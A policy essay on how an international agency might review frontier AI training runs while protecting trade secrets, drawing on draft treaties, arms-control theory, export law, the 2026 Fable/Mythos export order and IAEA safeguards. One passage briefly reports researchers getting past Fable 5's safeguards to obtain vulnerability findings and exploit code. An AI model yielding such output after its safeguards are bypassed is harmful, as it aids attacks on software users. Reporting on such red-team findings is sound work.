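# How an international body could review frontier AI training without leaking developers' secrets to rival states

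## What would reviewers see, and from whom must it be kept?

In a frontier training run, a developer trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The developer chooses a design and gathers data, and the chips adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called model weights, until it predicts the data well. Further training on set tasks then shapes what the model can do. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

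Suppose a developer needed an international organisation's consent before starting a frontier training run. To review its application properly, the organisation's officials would have to see some of the most valuable industrial secrets in the world, and some of those officials would be citizens of states that badly want those secrets.

No such body exists. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already existed when states wrote the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas an AI treaty would have to create its own agency. There are many proposals, but none would require international approval for frontier runs. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a moratorium on dangerous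 AI development. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) leaves approval to national regulators and has an international agency monitor them. The *Tentative Draft* requires prior approval by an international agency, but only for smaller runs. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP (single arithmetic operations on the chips) unless a two-thirds vote grants an exception. Belfield puts GPT-4, a 2023 model, at twenty times that limit.

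### Secrecy in the proposals

Under Article IV of the *Tentative Draft*, a state must report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it begins. The report includes all the training code. Agency staff also get supervised access to all the data, which is logged and protected against copying. They may ask for the finished model and for checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. If the agency does not answer within thirty days, the run counts as approved, unless the agency extends the period. The agency keeps what it learns confidential unless it finds a violation, in which case every member state receives enough information to judge the matter.

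Article X comes closest to a general promise of secrecy, but it binds only the agency division that collects intelligence from member states and whistleblowers. That division must "take precautions to protect commercial, industrial, security, and state secrets", though the article specifies neither a method nor a penalty. Revealing a whistleblower's identity without authority violates the treaty, but the article attaches no such consequence to leaking a trade secret. The rules are tighter for inspectors who visit a suspected site. Both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve them, and they owe "absolute care" to the inspected state's sensitive information. Article IV has no similar rule about who may read the training code.

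Under Article XIII, agency officials test models and other states get at most a summary, unless the Director-General thinks fuller disclosure may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A developer would have to take that exception seriously. The drafters call their text illustrative and leave most details to annexes, so some of these gaps may be unfinished work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a closely related text with the same caveat.

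The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not represent the UN's position, defines verification as confirming claims about a model or a training run without compromising the system's security or proprietary information. The brief outlines a scheme in which developers notify their government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model. Companies that rent out computing power would check for that notice before granting access, and a licensing system could follow. The brief also warns that even basic facts, such as location or computing capacity, can reveal other strategic information.

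### The secrets

An application for a frontier run would draw on seven kinds of secret, which differ in their value to a rival, their size, and how long they stay valuable. Size deserves as much attention as value because it determines how a secret can leak. The estimates below are rough judgements.

Model weights are the most valuable secret, since a thief who has them avoids the whole cost of training. They are also too large to memorize. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes, which would take almost four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The weights lose value once rivals have trained a model as good, perhaps within a year.

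Algorithmic secrets are unpublished training methods. Many can be stated in one sentence, such as which step to change or which promising idea failed at large scale. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call algorithms potentially extremely sensitive information. A method that halves the cost of one training run may do the same for the next, so the secret keeps its value until somebody publishes or rediscovers it.

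The data mixture is the proportions in which a developer combines web text, code, scientific papers and other material. The data may fill many terabytes, but the proportions fit on a page and can save a rival months of experiments. Reinforcement-learning environments are simulated tasks on which the model practises and is scored automatically. They are software, too long to memorise but easy to copy, and they stay useful as long as models still fail at the tasks.

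Compute plans (how many chips, where, from when) amount to a few numbers, which lose their value once the data centre is up and visible. Security arrangements matter mainly because they protect the weights. Some last for years, since a developer can change a password in a minute but can hardly alter a building. Most unreleased test results lose their value on the day of release, but a list of weaknesses, such as prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, stays useful while the model is in service.

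Algorithmic secrets are the hardest to protect during a review, though they are not the most valuable. They are still highly valuable, stay useful for a long time, and are small enough for a person to memorize.

### Who wants them, and how they would get out

Developers' secrets must be kept from rival firms, thieves, and the governments of the reviewers' countries of citizenship. These governments pose a particular difficulty because they can ask reviewers for the secrets instead of stealing them. Testifying before the US Congress for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a former member of OpenAI's board argued that the US government needs both to protect leading developers' trade secrets and to monitor what they build, and that these aims need not conflict. That is plausible when the developer and its monitors are under the same government, but an international reviewer may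 answer to a government from which the developer needs to keep its secrets.

Rival firms want whatever makes their next model cheaper or better. Thieves, including criminals and foreign intelligence services, may be able to steal secrets directly from developers rather than through the reviewing body. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a developer can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. A developer with weak security has less to lose from a review because, as Harack and colleagues point out, a check exposes nothing new if spies already hold everything it could reveal. But a reviewing body that stored material from every developer would be a more attractive target than any one of them.

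Secrets could leave through four channels:

- A reviewer's memory. It holds little, and no search at the door can empty it.
- Copied files, such as photographs of a screen or documents on a storage device.
- The reviewing body's computers, which an intruder could enter without the help of any reviewer.
- The body's reports. A refusal that gives its reasons tells every member state something about the run.

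### An example dossier

Suppose a developer in state A applies to begin a frontier training run. The review team includes one person from state B, A's main rival in AI, and one from state C, a neutral state with no frontier developer. The developer's dossier has eight items, all invented for this example.

| Item | Content in the example | Why a reviewer needs it | What a rival would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
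| Chip count and compute | 500,000 chips for 100 days; 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP | To see which rules apply, and to compare the claim with later measurements | A's computing reserves and the developer's efficiency |
| Architecture | The design of the network, with one unpublished change | To judge whether the compute figure understates the model's likely ability | The unpublished change |
| Data mixture | Shares of web text, code, science and machine-written text | To look for hazardous material, such as data on pathogens | A tested recipe |
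| Training environments | 4,000 practice tasks, some in computer security | To learn which skills the developer is cultivating | Ready-made tasks, and a view of the developer's priorities |
| Capability forecast | Expected scores in coding, biology and hacking | To decide which precautions must come before the run | Early warning of what A will be able to do, and when |
| Safety test plan | The tests, their dates, and the results that would stop the run | To check that the developer would notice danger in time | A list of what the developer does not test |
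| Security plan | Guards, network layout, staff vetting, known weak points | To judge whether thieves could take the weights | A guide to taking them |
| Access to checkpoints | Saved weights at four stages of training | To test the model itself and not a forecast of it | The model |

The forecast, the test plan and the security details match what Belfield expects a pre-run risk assessment to contain. Code and checkpoints appear in Article IV.

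Reviewers could work out from the first row alone how efficiently the developer uses its chips, which the developer never disclosed. The *Tentative Draft* takes as its unit of computing power a chip that can perform 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. If the developer's chips match that unit, half a million of them running at full capacity for 100 days could perform about 4.3 × 10^27 operations. The application lists 1.7 × 10^27, about 40% of that maximum. This percentage measures engineering skill, and competitors would like to know it. The reviewer from B could remember the figure and take it home without any document, and the reviewer from C could pass it on just as easily, as a favour or under pressure.

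A reviewer who only had to know whether the run exceeded a limit could have worked from a yes or a no. Much of the argument about international review depends on how many of the eight rows can be reduced to that kind of answer.

### Transparency against security

Political scientists encountered this problem in arms control long before anyone proposed licensing AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states spend so much on weapons when an agreement to limit them would leave both sides better off.

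1. Arming is expensive. Two rivals could reach the same settlement by negotiation and save the money, so both stand to gain from a deal.
2. Either might cheat in secret. Monitoring must make detection likely enough that cheating does not pay. This is the transparency requirement.
3. Monitoring also reveals things that have nothing to do with compliance. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may learn how to attack the base.
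4. Past a certain level of openness, the monitoring state does better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. Openness has to stay below that level. This is the security requirement.
5. If the least openness that deters cheating is greater than the most that is safe, no level of monitoring satisfies both requirements, and the states make no agreement.

The second step has a precise form. In slightly simplified notation, a state will not cheat covertly if

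δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that monitoring catches a secret effort in a given period, λ is the chance that the effort succeeds in that period, and k is its cost. G is what the cheat gains from success, compared with its position under punishment. S is the surplus from the deal, and δ is the weight states give the next period. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. The transparency requirement, τ_min, is the smallest τ that satisfies the inequality. It rises when cheating works faster or brings a larger gain. The security requirement sets an upper limit on τ, τ_max. An agreement that depends on inspection is possible only if τ_min ≤ τ_max.

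The historical evidence comes from case studies. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction after the mid-1990s, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because, on Coe and Vaynman's reading, it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow the regime. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while limits on large warships succeeded because spies could count the ships without anyone's permission. The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's cases make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, so the trade-off arose in important places, but this does not show that it alone decided the outcome. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before the technical problem of proving compliance matters.

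Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst where the monitored activity resembles civilian work and takes place in buildings that hold other secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, finds both features in large computing clusters, which may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once. A monitor confirming the size of a training run could also learn how fast a state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks lie.

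Prior approval looks even harder than the declared and monitored runs Daley has in mind. In the example dossier, the damaging information is often the very thing reviewers need to see, because nobody can assess an unpublished architecture without learning about it. In an arms inspection, it usually sits next to what the inspectors came to see. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state exploits what it learns by abandoning the deal, through attack or counter-arming. State B could put A's method into its own next application and still be, on paper, a member in good standing.

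The standard reply is that better techniques widen the range between τ_min and τ_max. Harack and colleagues observe that a check which proves compliance and reveals nothing else may involve no trade-off. Coe and Vaynman's own model supports this, since it implies that a deal is always available if openness gives the monitoring state no advantage, however strong the temptation to cheat and even if the monitoring is imperfect. Candidate techniques include cryptographic checks, sealed hardware, and data centres that rival states build and guard together.

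Most of this equipment is not ready. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification, but say that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for verification hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

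Better tools may not always help. Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that technology that improves monitoring can also improve espionage, and Daley applies this to AI. Software that spots a forbidden run in a stream of chip records can also work out a laboratory's schedule of experiments from them, and a rival can store the records and analyse them again when software improves. States that fear this will hand over less, which will make their partners less certain and lead them to ask for more. Daley's answer is filterability, which means that the compliance claim should be separable from other information and that the inspected party should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He describes it as conjecture that anyone can achieve this for frontier computing against a hostile state.

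Filtering suits some rows of the dossier much better than others. A machine might check whether a run stayed below a limit and report only the answer, since that question has a definite one. But judging whether an unfamiliar architecture makes the capability forecast too low currently requires a person to read the architecture.

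## May foreign reviewers lawfully examine a frontier model today?

If a person has to read the architecture, that person's nationality matters legally as well as for security. In the United States, a foreign reviewer could probably read most of the example dossier today, but the government could forbid this at any time by sending the developer a letter. It sent Anthropic such a letter in June 2026, and the letter took effect the same evening.

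### The deemed-export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, treats releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country (*§ 734.13 Export*, 2016). This is called a deemed export. Technology can be released through conversation or by letting someone look at something that reveals it. A foreign reviewer who reads a page of training code in a California office has therefore received an export, even if they copy nothing.

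The rule requires the developer to get a licence only if it would need one to send the same material to the reviewer's country, which depends mostly on whether the material is on the Commerce Control List. The Biden administration added the weights of advanced models to the list in January 2025, and the Trump administration then abandoned the measure. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the measure as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. Older entries on the list might still cover parts of the dossier, such as the practice tasks in computer security or the data on pathogens.

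Suppose state A is the United States. If the material is controlled for state B, the developer must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security for a separate licence for B's reviewer, since the Bureau returns any application that names two people. The Bureau's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) call for a passport, a visa, a record of military service and a résumé with every gap explained. The Bureau's policy is to approve an application if the applicant accepts its conditions and there is no unacceptable risk of diversion to unauthorised uses or users, but diversion is what A would fear from B's reviewer.

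A seconded reviewer's employer can also trigger a licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, discuss an Indian citizen on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List, a register of bodies under special export restrictions. The technology needs no licence for India, but the company sharing it must still apply for one, because the visitor still works for the listed organisation and a disclosure to him counts as a disclosure to his employer. A reviewer on loan from a listed government laboratory in B would presumably be in the same position.

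A reviewer from an allied state would often need no licence, but a review team can hardly work without sharing information, and that sharing may need its own authorisation. If the ally's reviewer explains the unpublished architectural change to the colleague from B, that may be a new release to B. Sending a technical report to the body's headquarters abroad is an ordinary export. Anyone who receives technology under a deemed-export licence must also certify in writing that they will not pass it on without the required authorisation.

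The Commerce rule classifies dual nationals by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Someone born in B who became British last year counts as British, and a Briton who has since settled permanently in B counts as a national of B. The rule does not apply to a citizen of B with an American green card. In unclear cases the Bureau looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties. The rules on arms exports are stricter because they count every citizenship a person holds or has ever held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. The Commerce rule gives limited protection to a host state worried about espionage, since the order in which someone acquired their passports is a poor guide to which government they would help.

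### The Fable and Mythos order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Accounts differ on how serious this was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could do the same. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes the former White House AI czar David Sacks on the "operability of a cyber weapon".

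In a letter on 12 June, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. The department threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that day that the requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. The department relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation against diversion to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers knew of no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners.

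Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. On 26 June a second letter allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. On 30 June the Department withdrew the requirement for both models, and public access to Fable returned the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the Bureau later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

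Anthropic could not have sorted its users by nationality quickly. The R Street Institute points out that people do not state their nationality when they open an account and can easily disguise their location. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies to look for internal tools that sent requests to the models automatically, since a foreign employee might be using one without logging in.

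A reviewing body would have less trouble with its own staff, a few dozen named officials with passports on file, than with the developer's. Rozenshtein notes that even a control limited to model weights would apply to every employee who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, possibly including the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government. In the example, the engineer who devised the unpublished architectural change might be unable to work on it or explain it to the reviewers.

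In its 26 June letter, the Department avoided the problem of sorting individuals by approving institutions instead. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter as lifting the licence requirement for the organisations on an attached list "and their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's foreign employees too. This is the most useful precedent in the episode for an international body, but it is limited because the organisations were American, the government did not publish its criteria for choosing them, and the exemption took two weeks to arrive.

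The Department's authority to issue the original order is doubtful. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau had treated remote use of cloud software as not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the existing law did not cover it. The government's best argument concerns distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Harvard Law Review responds that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, it argues, the chance that someone might laboriously extract a model's abilities should not make each answer an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the Department dropped the requirement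 a week later.

These arguments would protect a tester who only sends questions to a running model, but they would do little for someone reviewing the example dossier, who would read the model's architecture and handle saved checkpoints. Harvard Law Review itself concedes that access to weights is probably a release of technology. The disputed part of the June order was its application to ordinary users, and the Department has a much stronger legal case for restricting what a reviewer would need.

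### British testers and the White House

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, is about the closest existing thing to a foreign reviewer. It tests American models before release and helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to compel access and relies on developers' goodwill.

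In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Politico reporting cited in Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An official said the request was made "Because they're American companies" and that the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. By then, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations without giving it to the Institute.

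On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision, and the next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that access had been restored. Asked whether it would last, he told Bloomberg that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit. In mid-November Cavanaugh and Camilleri described access as restored, but warned that the Institute could no longer take it for granted.

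A request from Washington caused the seventeen-day interruption. The Institute had no right of access to the models that Washington would have needed to override. The United States wanted to examine the models first, and the official's explanation did not suggest that British testers might leak anything. Other host states might also want to go first, however trustworthy the reviewers are.

### Brussels and Beijing

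The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the legal power that the British institute lacks. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply with the Act. If that is not enough, or if a model may pose a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself. It can appoint outside experts and request access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and apply to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, but they do not include approving a training run in advance.

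Article 78 obliges the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, explicitly including source code. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary, must secure it against intruders, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The article does not distinguish between officials by nationality, although the Union has 27 member states. But those states are close partners under a common court, so the arrangement is weak evidence of what A would accept from B.

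The AI Office's powers also do not override American export law. If the Commerce Department repeated its June order, American law would bar a developer from sending source code to Brussels without a licence, even though withholding it could break European law.

Chinese developers face comparable restrictions. China's law on state secrets extends to science and technology, and an organisation that needs to share a state secret with a foreigner must first get official approval and a confidentiality agreement. The Export Control Law of 2020 resembles the deemed-export rule in that a Chinese citizen or company counts as exporting a controlled item when they provide it to a foreign person or organisation. A separate catalogue restricts the export of listed technologies, and in 2020 the government added several kinds of AI to it. Under Article 36 of the Data Security Law, nobody may give data stored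 in China to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without permission. An international reviewing body might count as one, so a cautious developer would ask the Chinese government before sharing data with it. If B were China, A's reviewers would find it as hard to get lawful access to B's dossiers as B's reviewers would to get access to A's.

### What the law would have to change

The US government shows little interest in a treaty. Business Standard reported that President Trump called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme" in September. But if states did agree to international review, they would need to change three parts of their law.

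Developers would need a standing licence to disclose an application to any reviewer whom the body designates, unless the host state has refused that reviewer in advance, as states can refuse nuclear inspectors. Individual licences would be too slow, because a team of twelve could need twelve licence applications, each specifying where the reviewer would see the technology and for what purpose. The licence should cover the institution, as the 26 June exemption did, and allow reviewers of different nationalities to talk to one another and send their findings to headquarters. It should also allow the developer's foreign staff to answer questions. In the United States, the licence would have to be an act of Congress, or a treaty with equal force in domestic law, because a reviewing body could hardly rely on a licence that the Commerce Department can cancel with a letter sent one evening.

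Reviewers would need immunity from prosecution for their official work. The 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities already gives this to UN officials and makes the organisation's archives inviolable. The drawback is that a host state could not try a reviewer who leaked secrets unless the body waived the immunity. Reviewers' immunity also would not protect the developer, so national law would have to protect the company that hands over the dossier. The threat in the June letter was directed at Anthropic, which would have been the exporter, and the *Deemed Export FAQs* count diplomats among the foreign nationals to whom a release can be an export.

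The hardest change would be limiting what the host state may withhold. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes safeguards for America's voluntary review, under which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. The safeguards are a fixed maximum period, written reasons, a right of appeal, and release by default when time runs out. Most of them would carry over to a treaty. The host state could have a set number of days to identify the item it wished to withhold, give its reason, and offer the reviewers another way to answer their question.

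When Washington withheld models from the British institute, the developers could still release them without the test. If a training run could not start without the international body's consent, a host state that withheld evidence would delay its own developer, which would give it a strong reason to cooperate. The *Tentative Draft* would weaken that incentive for smaller runs, because it approves them by default after thirty days. A host state that insisted on examining the evidence first for thirty days could use up all of the agency's time. The approval period should therefore start only when the reviewers have the whole dossier.

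## How has the IAEA protected industrial secrets?

The IAEA already does something close to what a reviewing body would have to do. It sends inspectors of many nationalities into nuclear plants whose owners compete with one another. The IAEA (1983) reports that they made almost 1,700 inspections at about 500 facilities in 1982. The inspections are part of "safeguards", the Agency's system of reports, measurements and inspections for detecting states that divert nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons.

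States worried from the start that inspections would expose trade secrets. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection, but not the five recognised nuclear powers. The states without weapons feared that this would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage against competitors in those five countries.

### The written rules

The IAEA's oldest rule protecting industrial secrets is Article VII.F of its Statute, in force since 1957. Staff may not take instructions from anyone outside the Agency or disclose industrial secrets they learn through their work. The Statute alone does not give inspectors access to a plant. *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013) explains that a state does not accept safeguards merely by joining the Agency. The state must consent, usually by signing a separate agreement, and most of the protection for secrets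 is in the model texts on which states base those agreements.

The first of these texts, the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), also known as INFCIRC/66, requires the Agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" (paragraph 13). An inspector who learns a secret may tell only the Director General and colleagues whom the Director General authorises to know it because of their duties. Paragraph 14 forbids the Agency to pass what it learns to any state, but its Board of Governors, on which member states sit, may receive specific information that the Agency's work requires.

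A second model, INFCIRC/153 of 1972, covers all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. Paragraph 5 repeats the duty of secrecy and tightens the rule on publication. Under the 1968 text, the Board could publish summarised lists of inspected items on its own authority, but under paragraph 5 the states concerned must agree.

Two other paragraphs do more than require confidentiality. Under paragraph 8, the Agency may require only the minimum information it needs. If a state considers some design information especially sensitive, the Agency must be prepared to read it on the state's premises. The state can keep the documents as long as inspectors can return to read them again.

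Inspectors divide a plant into "material balance areas" so that they can measure everything that enters and leaves each one. Under paragraph 46(b)(iv), a state may ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors then account for the material on both sides of the step without studying the step itself.

In the example dossier, the developer could apply the rule in paragraph 8 to its architecture and security plan. This would stop reviewers from copying the information but not from remembering it. A boundary around the sensitive step would protect more, because reviewers would not need to read about that step.

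The third model, the Additional Protocol of 1997, gave inspectors access to more places and so needed a more flexible way to protect secrets. Article 7 introduced managed access, or inspection under negotiated limits. A state can request it to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety and security requirements, or to stop the spread of information that would help someone build a weapon. A plant manager might cover a machine or keep inspectors to an agreed route. But the limits must not stop inspectors from obtaining "credible assurance" that nobody is doing undeclared nuclear work at the site.

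That condition puts the inspectors' need for an answer ahead of secrecy when the two conflict. An AI rule modelled on Article 7 would therefore require the developer to reveal the unpublished architectural change if reviewers could not judge the training run without knowing about it.

### Choosing the inspectors

States have also protected secrets by choosing who sees them. The Statute lets the Agency designate inspectors for a country after consulting its government. The 1972 model gave governments more power. Under paragraph 9, the Agency needs the state's consent to each inspector. Paragraph 85 sets out the procedure:

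1. The Director General sends the state the official's name, qualifications, nationality and grade.
2. The state has thirty days to reply.
3. If it accepts, the Director General may designate the official as an inspector for that state.
4. If it objects, then or at any later time, the Agency must propose somebody else.

Neither paragraph requires the state to give a reason. Under Article 11 of the Additional Protocol, an inspector whom the Board has approved now counts as accepted unless the state rejects them within three months, so a government can no longer block an appointment by not replying.

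States can easily abuse the power to refuse inspectors. The IAEA reported that by 1983 some states had refused all inspectors of particular nationalities, and others had tried to limit how many inspectors the Agency could designate for them. Both practices made it harder for the Agency to deploy its small inspectorate. Under Paragraph 9, the Director General can refer repeated refusals to the Board if they impede inspections, but no Director General had done so by then. The Agency's staff preferred to persuade governments privately, which worked in some cases and failed in others.

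A reviewing body that copied this system would let state A refuse the reviewer from state B, and B would presumably refuse reviewers from A. The body would also run short of reviewers sooner than the IAEA ran short of inspectors, because far fewer people can judge a frontier architecture than can weigh and sample uranium. Setting a deadline for objections and counting silence as consent would reduce delays but would not prevent a blanket refusal.

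The Agency applies two nationality rules without any state having to request them. Inspectors never inspect their own country, and at least two inspectors of different nationalities visit the more important facilities. The presence of a second inspector makes it harder for the first to photograph a document or wander off, but doesn't prevent either from memorizing figures.

Designation also leaves a gap, because it controls who enters a country as an inspector but not who reads the results at headquarters. In principle, an official whom A had rejected could work in Vienna analysing data from A's plants, if the job required it. Only the Agency's internal rules on access to information would prevent this. The gap would be serious for a reviewing body, since most of the example dossier consists of documents that an official could read at a desk anywhere.

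### The internal secrecy regime

Governments gave those internal rules little attention until the mid-1990s, when the Agency asked for much more information. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reconstructs the argument from the committee's records. The first two drafts of the Additional Protocol had no article on confidentiality. The third had one sentence promising a "stringent regime". Japan objected that the sentence provided no mechanism, and pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention had a whole annex on confidentiality.

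The Agency's staff agreed that the article needed more detail, but did not want to write practical measures into a treaty that states could hardly ever amend. They were concerned about the physical protection of information and about leaks by current or retired employees. Every employee already took an oath on joining, and the staff were also considering penalty clauses like those in the chemical treaty.

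Several governments wanted more than an oath:

- Germany proposed that every member state should treat a leak by an Agency employee as a breach of its own secrecy laws.
- Spain wanted the text to spell out the Agency's own responsibility if it failed to keep a secret.
- South Korea proposed an independent commission, drawn from a small number of states, to check that inspectors followed the rules.
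- Brazil wanted the Agency and the injured state to use all available means against the people responsible. It also raised the difficulty of prosecuting inspectors who had left the Agency, and used this as an argument for giving the Agency less information.

None of these proposals appears as such in Article 15 of the final text. The article requires a regime that covers the handling of confidential information, staff employment conditions, and procedures for actual or alleged breaches, but it leaves the content of all three to the Agency. The Board of Governors must approve the regime and review it periodically. In March 1997 the Board "generally" endorsed the arrangements that the staff had described in a February paper, and asked for a supplement that took account of governments' suggestions. The staff sent further papers in 1997, 1998, 1999 and 2002.

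The Board's role gives states some reassurance, because governments that fear leaks can reject rules they think too weak. But the article does not commit governments to prosecute their own citizens for leaking another country's secrets, which the German proposal would have required. If immunity protected a reviewer from trial in the developer's country, a duty on the reviewer's home country to prosecute would at least give the developer somewhere to take a complaint, though prosecutors there would have little enthusiasm for the case if their own country had received the secret.

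### An enrichment plant

Uranium enrichment is the closest industrial parallel to frontier training. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need a few per cent, and weapons usually need about 90%. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms drift towards the wall, and long chains of centrifuges raise the concentration of uranium-235 step by step. The same machines can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, depending largely on how the operator connects them and how long the gas stays in them.

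A good centrifuge design is therefore kept secret both from competitors, who want it because it lowers the cost of fuel, and from some governments, which want it because it shortens the route to a bomb. An inspector who memorised a rotor's dimensions could help either, so managed access covers weapons-related information as well as trade secrets. An unpublished AI training method is likewise valuable to both competitors and governments.

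Yet inspectors can learn a great deal about an enrichment plant without seeing a rotor. They use material accountancy, a kind of bookkeeping with physical measurements. For each material balance area they calculate the "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Here PB is the amount present at the beginning of the period, X is the amount that came in, Y is the amount that went out, and PE is the amount that inspectors find at the end. The part in brackets is the amount that should be there according to the records.

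Suppose an empty enrichment plant receives 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains 7 kilograms of uranium-235. It ships out 100 kilograms of fuel enriched to 4.3% and keeps 900 kilograms of depleted uranium at 0.3%. The fuel contains 4.3 kilograms of uranium-235 and the depleted uranium contains 2.7, so nothing is missing. If the depleted uranium contained only 2.5 kilograms, inspectors would ask about the missing 0.2 kilograms, after allowing for measurement error. Inspectors don't need to know how the centrifuges work to make this check, so the operator can keep the design secret.

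Accountancy would not catch an operator who brought in undeclared uranium, enriched it to weapons grade and carried it out again, because the declared balance would still come out at zero. To rule this out, inspectors have to enter the machine hall, where they can look for pipes that do not match the declared layout and take swabs to test for highly enriched particles.

Inspectors do not need to see everything. The machines can stay behind covers if the pipework is visible. But an operator with a week's warning could remove extra pipes and clean the floor, so the timing of the visit matters. Paragraph 84 of the 1972 model allows the Agency to make some routine inspections without notice. The Additional Protocol allows extra visits, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a place on a site where inspectors are already working. Short notice partly makes up for the restricted view because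 the operator has little time to change what inspectors will see.

A developer could accept a similar bargain for some parts of a training run. Reviewers might arrive unannounced at a data centre and count chips along an agreed route, with the racks closed and the screens off.

### The record

The IAEA had no known leaks of industrial secrets up to 2010. Spain told the negotiators in 1996 that the Agency had never had a problem with confidentiality. In 2010 Rosenthal and colleagues wrote that they knew of no instance in which the Agency had violated its duty of secrecy under the 1972 model.

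Spain's remark is the better evidence, because Spain was arguing for a stronger article and citing a leak would have helped its case. Rosenthal and colleagues were writing for the US Department of Energy, part of a government that supported the system, and they were studying a negotiation rather than investigating leaks. Neither statement covers accusations made after January 2010.

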